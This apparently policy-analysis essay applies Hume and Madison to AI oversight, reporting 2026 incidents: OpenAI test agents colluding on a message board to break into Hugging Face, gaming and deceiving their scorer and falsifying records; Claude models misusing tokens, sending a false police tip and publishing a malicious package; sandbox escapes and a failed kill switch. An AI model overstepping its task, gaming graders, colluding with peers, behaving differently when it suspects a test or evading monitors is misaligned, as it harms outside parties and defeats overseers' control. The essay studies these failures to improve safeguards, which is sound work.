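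Verified access also reduces users' privacy. Anyone who asks a sensitive question has to link it to their verified identity, and the developer keeps the exchange. Anthropic says that it logs staff access to these records, deletes almost all of them after 30 days and doesn't train on them. The records would still include clients' unpatched security flaws, which thieves would want. The analyst firm Forrester raises another concern in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, which lists "potential government visibility" alongside "safety monitoring". Open weights have an advantage here because a hospital or a journalist can run the model on a private machine without telling anyone.

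This arrangement also gives the developer power. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity. A security company in the programme can offer its customers something its excluded rivals cannot. In the extreme case, a small group with exclusive use of a far stronger model might use it to seize power. When access depends on one company, everyone can also lose it at once, as happened in June when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks.

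The knave principle applies to the gatekeeper as much as to the applicants. Anthropic writes the criteria, judges the applications and decides when to withdraw access, and a rejected applicant's main recourse is to apply to Anthropic again after seven days. Anthropic may well be using this power fairly, but users have to trust that it is. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be best suited to such work in the medium term. Such a body could publish the criteria and hear appeals, and its staff would have no sales to gain or lose from their decisions.

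The case for broad access is strongest for defensive work in the lowest tiers, where public models were already good and the most people need help. Restriction is easier to justify for exploit development, where one bad user can do great damage and a few hundred expert teams can do much of the useful work. That justification weakens each time someone publishes an open model that can develop exploits equally well.

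## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and agents acting in groups

Identity checks and filters are aimed at a model's users, so they do not help when the model does something harmful that no user requested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The possible knave here was a group of about 1,200 agents, nearly all of them copies of one model.

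### The break-in

On 7 July, OpenAI began runs of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. The runs used tens of thousands of agents, many of which worked for days. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. It was told that any other method would fail. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. It had turned off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks, to find out the most that the models could do.

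The fullest account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and it worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July, one agent decided that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts the figure of about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

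According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

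Each agent had only narrow permissions. It could run code in a closed environment, install software and attack one target. OpenAI's main safeguard limited what the agents were able to do, and it failed because they found a way around it and told one another.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done, so they had no honest way to pass. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

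*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them a cheat that worked for every task. But they had also read the paper describing the test, which led them to believe that the scorer would examine a record of their work and fail them if they had obtained the flags improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

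OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, saying the agents were looking for task solutions to steal. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its count, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to tell apart. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score and were not motivated by hostility toward Hugging Face.

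In that respect they resembled Hume's knave, who responds to incentives. Hume wanted rewards to make selfish conduct useful, but OpenAI had set the incentives badly in this test, and when it reviewed the research model's training, it found that it had sometimes rewarded similar conduct there too. One agent cheated on a task that required it to recreate a program by studying its outputs. It got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

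The threat of failure worked badly too. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen a flag obtained by cheating, because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next. An agent that expects to fail anyway has nothing more to lose by cheating and has a reason to hide what it has done. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying records of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

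### Shutdown and lawsuit

OpenAI could have withdrawn the agents' permission earlier. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. It fixed the weakness they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet see why communication between agents mattered.

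OpenAI did not link the break-in to its agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Many of the agents had stopped on 12 July, before the lockout, probably because some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

A coalition of 15 states then demanded more information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and take any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI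 over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld the details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to its published reports.

Taking the profits would check the company through its own interest, since careless testing would no longer be profitable. But it could also discourage openness. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own publications about weaknesses in its monitoring, and a company that expects its publications to be used this way may publish less. METR similarly worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. A legal duty to report such incidents would help, because companies would then also risk a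 penalty for staying silent.

### Honour on the message board

Much of what METR found fits Hume's claim that honour restrains people less when they act in a party. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another decided to go on, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

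METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined it. A few held back. For example, one called the activity malicious and stayed out, while another kept using its stolen access but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines.

The agents also treated the board as an authority. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was happening. It found between three and six, none of which told a human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns with the board instead.

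Agents on the board did sometimes restrain one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the others to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first one dropped it. The vetoing agent was apparently the same one that had found the login details used against Hugging Face, so it objected to misleading one researcher while helping to break into a company.

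Hume also observed that people will do more for a party than for themselves. On the board, agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would help the others learn about the scorer. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressured them. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but gave in after concluding that its own prospects were "already near zero". METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

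This loyalty makes a group of agents harder to govern than the same number of knaves acting separately, because a threat to its score can't deter an agent that will give up that score for its peers.

The incident alone does not show how much of the misconduct was due to the group. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, but only about 1,200 used the board, and most of them were already looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when their tasks were harder and when they had worked longer. About 20% of the agents on the board were participating in the attack before one of them found a method that worked, and participation rose steeply just afterward. Hundreds may have joined because the attack had become easy, regardless of what their peers thought of it.

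Agents had also broken rules when working alone. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no option to set the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time. The agents' loyalty to one another may also come from training. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. A model trained differently might be less loyal to its peers.

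### Copies as checks on one another

Madison's remedy, setting ambition against ambition, works only if each part has the means and a motive to resist the others. The agents in July had separate tasks and scores, but none gained by exposing another or had an obvious way to do it.

The agents created rules for themselves. They claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off on changing them, and vetoed one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These rules mostly protected the group's work from its members' mistakes. Vetoes do little to protect outsiders when everyone who holds one has the same aim. The agents also did not always respect the rules. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it received none.

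Copies of a model may also make the same mistakes. One possible example is the agents' false belief that the scorer would read their records, since hundreds of them worked for days on that assumption. But they were also talking to one another, so the error could have spread by persuasion. The agents did correct some other mistakes. When one of them predicted the time of the next wave of system resets from very little evidence, others soon pointed out that it was wrong. They could compare that prediction with events, but an agent could not see how the scorer worked until it had submitted its answer and stopped running.

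An example with invented figures shows why shared errors matter for oversight. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If three such reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three will miss only 0.1% of harmful actions. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model and share a blind spot that covers 8% of harmful actions. Outside the blind spot, each copy independently misses about 2.2% of harmful actions, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. All three will then miss about 8% of harmful actions.

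In general, if *s* is the share of harmful actions in the common blind spot and *m* is the rate at which each copy misses other harmful actions, then *n* copies will all miss a share *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ of harmful actions. Adding copies reduces only the second term, so a hundred copies would still miss 8%.

The same problem affects Brennan's courts. They could work despite many corrupt judges because the judges came from a mixed population, but if every judge is a copy of the same model, an appeal may go to a judge with the same fault as the first.

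METR had a similar difficulty in its own investigation. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze them. METR found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the code. METR found no specific evidence that its analysts lied, but could not rule it out.

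However, a model can be a useful check if it has a different job. OpenAI offers customers a system in which another model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. When OpenAI ran this system on records of the July attack, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This supports Madison's idea that an office can give its holder a reason to resist. But the results are preliminary, and the agents did not know about this reviewer or try to deceive it.

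Using a different model for the review should reduce shared errors, but the size of the reduction depends on how different the models are. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined a board that the research model had started, so having two models did not prevent collusion, though both came from the same developer. The published figures omit how many copies of each model OpenAI had launched, so we can't tell from them which model was more likely to join.

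### Limiting the damage

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) summarises the usual advice on agents, which is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. This advice resembles Hume's maxim but does not depend on anyone's motives. Rescorla argues that models behave unpredictably even when nobody is attacking them, and that any text from a third party may contain instructions that turn an agent against its user. Nobody yet knows how to prevent either problem completely.

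How much damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its *tools*, the functions through which it acts on the world. Rescorla's example is an agent that books meetings. It needs one tool to see when people are free and another to send invitations. Developers can easily add more, because each tool comes with a description that the model can read. Some tools let an agent run any command on the user's computer. Under least privilege, the booking agent would have only the two tools it needs. A hijacker could then use it to send unwanted invitations but not to delete files.

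Rescorla's paper introduces policymakers to current practice and reports no new experiments. The July incident supports the paper's main advice, because the agents had clear instructions and ignored them. The incident also shows that limits set for one agent at a time can be too weak for a group. OpenAI warns in its report that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions that look harmless when assessed separately.

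Suppose that each agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out of its closed environment. If 100 agents are isolated from one another, the expected number that get out is 0.1. If they can share what they learn, one discovery lets them all out. The chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, so the expected number is 9.5. With 200 connected agents it is about 36. Doubling the group almost quadruples the expected number, so the loss is convex in the size of the group. A designer who sets limits for a group of agents should therefore ask what the whole group could do with the best discovery any member might make.

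Keeping agents apart can slow large tasks that they could finish sooner by sharing the work. OpenAI regards communication between agents as harmless in itself and does not propose to end it. For security, it recommends using several independent safeguards, all of which a group of agents would have to defeat at once. It also recommends testing them continually, since a small change to a system can open a gap that nobody notices.

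Better instructions help too. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside the test. In preliminary experiments, they did so less than a hundredth as often when run with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This change takes almost no effort. But if 1,000 agents in a large run would otherwise have attacked outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten that did, and those ten could tell the rest how to do it.

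### Rules for populations of agents

Some researchers want to design rules for groups of agents, much as Hume and Madison did for groups of politicians. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares several sets of rules experimentally. In the main experiment, an AI model works for an organisation called Alpha and has a confidential file that needs specialist attention. It can use a specialist inside Alpha or send the file to a better one at another organisation, Beta, but sending it without approval breaks the rules. The experiment made the internal option less and less rewarding to see when the model would send the file to Beta without approval.

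With no rule against sending the file, the model never sent it improperly when the two options had the same reward, but did so 20.8% of the time when the reward for the internal option was lowest. The table gives totals over 384 trials for each set of rules. Two of the sets use a *guard*, a program that can block the model's actions.

| Rules | Improper transfers | Tasks completed properly |
|---|---|---|
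| None | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Brief instruction | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed instruction and the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

Two sets of rules prevented every improper transfer. Models given the detailed instruction never attempted one. With the better guard, they made attempts in 51 trials, and the guard blocked them all. In 44 of those trials, the model then found a proper way to finish the task, so this limit on ability prevented very little useful work. The weaker guard failed because the file's label could change while the original restriction still applied. DeepSeek V3.2 was responsible for 18 of that guard's 22 failures. Two models never got past it, and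 testing only those two would have made it look safe.

Guards are still needed despite the success of the detailed instruction. Zero violations in 384 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, which would mean about 160 violations among 20,000 agents. The July agents also had an explicit rule about which methods they could use. A sound guard works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

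This experiment provides little evidence about groups, because only one model makes decisions in each trial. The specialists are part of the simulation and never act. In a smaller experiment of 960 trials, four agents drew on a shared resource, with a cap on what they could take. Telling the agents the size of the cap changed how much they asked for, even though the cap itself was the same. This is evidence that how a rule is presented can affect several agents at once, but none of these trials allowed agents to form alliances or make up their own rules, as the agents in the July incident did.

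*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) is about such open-ended groups and begins with the July incident. It takes seven principles from research on human institutions. Agents should contribute to the resources they share, and anyone with authority over them should be accountable and open to challenge. Conflicting functions should be separate, judgments should be independent, and errors should be open to criticism and correction. Humans should set the goals, and the rules should change as people learn how they work.

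Several of these principles address problems that Hume and Madison did not have. An operator can copy or replace an agent at will, so a bad reputation may have little effect on it. Törnberg therefore wants an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent, with records of what the agent did and which model it ran on. To reduce shared errors, reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and should record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. This would restore some of the separation that Madison's remedy depends on.

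Törnberg presents the principles as proposals and warns that rules made for humans may not suit agents. The paper describes MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI researchers that puts five of the principles into practice. It also suggests experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules.

The July incident is a reason to doubt one of the priorities. Törnberg's first principle is meant to prevent *free-riding*, in which members of a group enjoy its benefits without contributing. This is common in human groups, but METR saw no sign of it on the message board. The agents contributed readily, even to their own detriment, and a rule that rewarded contributions might have made the attack more effective.

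The principle of human direction seems more useful here. An agent that noticed the attack had no clear way to tell a person about it. Developers could provide a reporting channel, which would fit Pettit's advice to consider adding options before penalties. The channel might achieve little by itself, since so few agents considered reporting. Developers could test this with Törnberg's method, by giving some groups of agents the channel and other groups both the channel and a reward for using it. The reward would supply the personal motive that Madison thought necessary, though it would also give agents a reason to make false reports.

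## Internet access for successive models at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both removed internet access from models under development, whether or not a particular model had misused it. The two companies release new versions every few months, and it would be convenient to let each version inherit its predecessor's permissions. But a new version may behave quite differently, and a guard or reporting channel that worked with the previous model has to work with the new one too.

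### Claude on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, both in evaluations and in work for its own staff. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four groups: exploiting basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

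In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop, and says they had minimal real-world impact.

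The false tip in that headline came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent sample tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Haiku 4.5 wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

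Haiku 4.5 had nothing to gain from this, so it was not a knave in Hume's sense. Anthropic thinks it was only producing sample content. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not mention ordinary forms. Under least privilege, Anthropic would have listed the few actions the task needed and blocked the rest, so a gap in the list would have prevented some sample tasks without affecting the police.

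Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site's filter marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it. A worse-behaved model with the same permission could have named an innocent person or sent thousands of plausible tips. Haiku 4.5 submitted the form on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

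Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". The restriction limits what every model can do, and no model can earn an exemption by behaving well, because lifting the restriction depends on the monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such monitor, which Anthropic had already introduced in August. It is a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

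### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI first tried to match its restrictions to each model's abilities. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation for research systems and described a two-week pause in some training. The strictest security applied to all cyber-related work and to Astra, then an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI monitored reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations with tools, but only for models at least as capable as its Sol models. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

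OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it watched, which is a good reason to reserve it for the models that can do the most damage. Ranking models by hacking ability is sensible for hacking risks, but it gives very little guidance about false reports like the Philadelphia tip, since submitting a form takes no special skill.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the company's kill switch had also failed, so OpenAI was less able to withdraw the model's access than it had appeared.

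OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release, so a model must qualify again each time its permissions widen. Models released to customers can browse the web, but only after safety training and with the safeguards OpenAI adds for release.

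The offline environments need checking as well. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models, when set to attack these environments, found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI made repairs before it resumed frontier training. But a later model may find a way out that the current ones missed, so both the environment and the model's conduct have to be tested again for each version.

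OpenAI wants to go further and require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

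### Newer models that behaved worse

Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found that a newer model is not always more reliable than the one before it. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Clearer evidence barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof.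 A company that automatically gave Mythos 5 the same permissions as Opus 4.7 would have given them to a more reckless model.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it would not justify much trust, because a model that acts this way in 30% of such situations has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

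Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July, during a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, though when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested.

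The second finding makes the first hard to interpret. Suppose a model attacks 40% of the time when it thinks a target is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a quarter of the trials, researchers will measure an attack rate of 30%. If its successor follows the same pattern but suspects a test in three-quarters of the trials, they will measure 10%, although real targets are in as much danger as before.

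A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation could also raise the measured attack rate. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, so they might attack a target they believed was real less often than the measured rate suggests. Researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its surroundings, and check that its beliefs had changed, before they could use a fall in the attack rate as evidence of better character.

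OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters attributes this explanation to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If permissions had passed automatically from GPT-6 Astra to its successor, GPT-6.1 would have received them despite its test results. Permanently barring the Astra line because of those results would also have excluded GPT-6.2, which OpenAI judged fit for release.

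Tests also become outdated. Anthropic found that leading models would blackmail people in invented workplace scenarios, and it has since reported substantial progress on those tests. But further case studies on its alignment blog describe agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person standing in for the user. A developer that renewed permissions based only on the blackmail tests would have missed all four behaviours.

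### Twenty versions of a model

Even a small risk per version adds up. Suppose a developer gives internet access to 20 successive versions, each with an independent 2% chance of being untrustworthy, meaning that it would do serious harm with the access. The developer may be right to bet on any single version, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is untrustworthy is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

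Requiring access to be renewed for each version lowers this figure, because the developer withholds access until a review is complete. If the review detects 80% of untrustworthy versions, each version has a 0.4% chance of being untrustworthy and passing. Over 20 versions, the chance that at least one untrustworthy version passes is 7.7%. If the review also wrongly rejects 5% of trustworthy versions, the developer should expect to lose the use of about one trustworthy version in the series.

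OpenAI has used a form of renewal for a model deployed internally. Before redeploying the model, the company replayed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Such a test is better evidence than a promise to monitor more closely, although replaying known failures can't show how the model will behave in situations nobody has recorded.

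An expiry date can limit how long an untrustworthy version keeps its access after passing review. If such a version would otherwise keep access for 12 months, but its permission expires every three months and each renewal review has an independent 50% chance of detecting the problem, it will keep access for 5.6 months on average. The average rises to 7.5 months if every renewal review uses the same test and a version that passes the first always passes the rest. New tests are therefore more useful than frequent repetitions of an old one.

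Expiry also changes the default, so that permission ends unless someone renews it. Some company rules already set dates for review, but not for ending access. Under European rules, OpenAI has committed to reassess at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do. This second requirement matters more than the six-month schedule, because Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June.

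Withdrawing access leaves the 33% unchanged but reduces the harm that follows. How much it helps depends on the slowest step. OpenAI can now halt a job in 35 seconds, but that speed would have made no difference in Philadelphia, where 72 days passed before anyone noticed the tip. Withdrawing access also cannot remove a malicious package from the 15 systems that have already installed it.

### When versions share their faults

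The calculation assumes the versions' faults are independent, but successive models from one company share much of their training. In the table, each version still has a 2% chance of being untrustworthy, but some of that risk comes from a fault that would affect every version.

| Source of each version's 2% risk | Chance that at least one of 20 is untrustworthy | Chance that all 20 are |
|---|---|---|
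| Separate faults only | 33% | Almost zero |
| Half from a shared fault, half from separate faults | 19% | 1% |
| Shared fault only | 2% | 2% |

The expected number of untrustworthy versions is 0.4 in every row. Correlation makes it less likely that any version is untrustworthy but more likely that many are, so a company that runs several versions at once could have all of them fail together. If each additional failure does more harm than the last, the bottom row may be the worst of the three, despite having only a 2% chance of any failure.

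Correlation also affects how well one version's record predicts the next version's trustworthiness. If faults are separate, the twentieth version's risk is still exactly 2% after 19 trustworthy predecessors. In the middle row, 19 trustworthy predecessors rule out the shared fault and cut the risk to 1%. But if the only earlier version the developer has seen there was untrustworthy, the next version's risk rises to about 50%, because there is an even chance that the fault was shared. Developers should therefore carry distrust over from one model to the next much more readily than trust.

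Anthropic's four incidents resemble the middle row. They involved four different models, and Anthropic identified recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in favour of continuing the task across them, at different levels of severity. Its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, partly because they had never included an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. This kind of gap lowers the chance of detection for every version at once, so the 80% in the earlier calculation is too optimistic for faults of this kind.

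Hume had more reason to learn from past ministers than AI developers have to learn from past models. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that "mankind are so much the same, in all times and places" that history has nothing new to teach on the subject. Ministers differ in ambition and ability, but a designer who has studied many of them knows roughly the range to expect. AI developers change that range when they change how they train their models. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5, and other changes to training could just as easily introduce a fault that no earlier Claude model had.

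### Whether a model has interests

Hume proposed governing a knave by controlling something the knave wants. To do the same with a model, a designer would need to know what it wants, and the best evidence concerns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

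This preference could work like an interest, and since the developer controls the grader, rewarding restraint might produce it. But the July agents also cared about a scorer, and they spent days trying to deceive it. Wanting a grader's approval gives a model a reason to behave well only where it thinks the grader can see, and there may be no grader during ordinary use. The preference also changed within one training run, so a check that suits one version may do little to restrain the next. And because the run left out safety training, the results may not apply to models that have had it.

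Other models seem to have acted more on principle. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant on an invented safety team at Anthropic and came across conflicting results about a forthcoming model. It had been instructed to do the right thing even when that was hard, and it defied a fictional version of the company's chief executive. In Anthropic's later case studies, some models protected another model or tried to steer a colleague against the user's instructions. It is not obvious that a salary or fine would restrain an agent with such motives, and neither would have stopped Haiku 4.5, which seems to have had no aim beyond completing its sample task.

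In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights so that they have interests the law can affect. The proposal concerns future systems that match human abilities and pursue long-term goals that may conflict with ours. Without legal rights, they argue, such a system and the people around it are in a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch it off or take whatever it produces, so it has a reason to disempower them first, and they have a reason to act before it does. A ban on cruelty to AI would not change this. But if the system could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides could make small bargains that benefit them. Each bargain would make the next more credible, and eventually both sides would have more to lose from conflict than to gain.

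This is a check by interest, of the kind Hume admired in the House of Commons, and it would give a misaligned system a reason not to attack even if no one had corrected its goals. Rapid replacement seriously weakens that reason. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth 1 unit a month to a model, and that a successful attack is worth 10 units once but ends all trade. A model that expects to operate for three years gains 36 units from trade, so it does not attack. A model that expects its developer to replace it after six months gains only 6, so it attacks unless it cares about what its successors will receive.

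It is also unclear who would own the property, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, and a contract with one version might not bind or benefit the next, whose goals may differ. Property would also let an untrustworthy system buy computing power or pay people to help it, which would make it more able to do harm. Finally, the bargain lasts only while each side has something the other needs and neither can safely take it by force. Salib and Goldstein's argument is more promising for stable, long-lived systems than for a model that its developer replaces every few months, and it gives no reason to connect such a model to the internet now.

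### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has tried to persuade its models to accept limits for reasons other than self-interest. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes the character and priorities it wants the model to have. People can't yet verify an AI's values, and until they can, the constitution asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to a decision through legitimate channels, but it should not deceive its overseers, escape monitoring or resist correction and shutdown. It should also behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

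The reasoning is close to Hume's. Anthropic treats Claude's acceptance of oversight as insurance in case training has gone wrong without Claude or anyone else noticing, though it does not assume that Claude's values are bad. It admits that a model with good judgment may therefore sometimes hold back when acting alone would have been right. In return, Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust grows. It considers giving them power that people could not take back a much larger step, and wants to avoid doing so now where possible.

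If a model really accepts this argument, restrictions should cause little of the resentment Frey feared. But the constitution works on the model's motives, so the flawed training it is meant to insure against can also make it fail. Claude Mythos 5 came out five months after the constitution was published and still attacked real systems. A model could also learn to repeat the argument without acting on it. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is a reason not to trust a model's own account of its attitude to oversight.

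### A uniform ban or an earned permission

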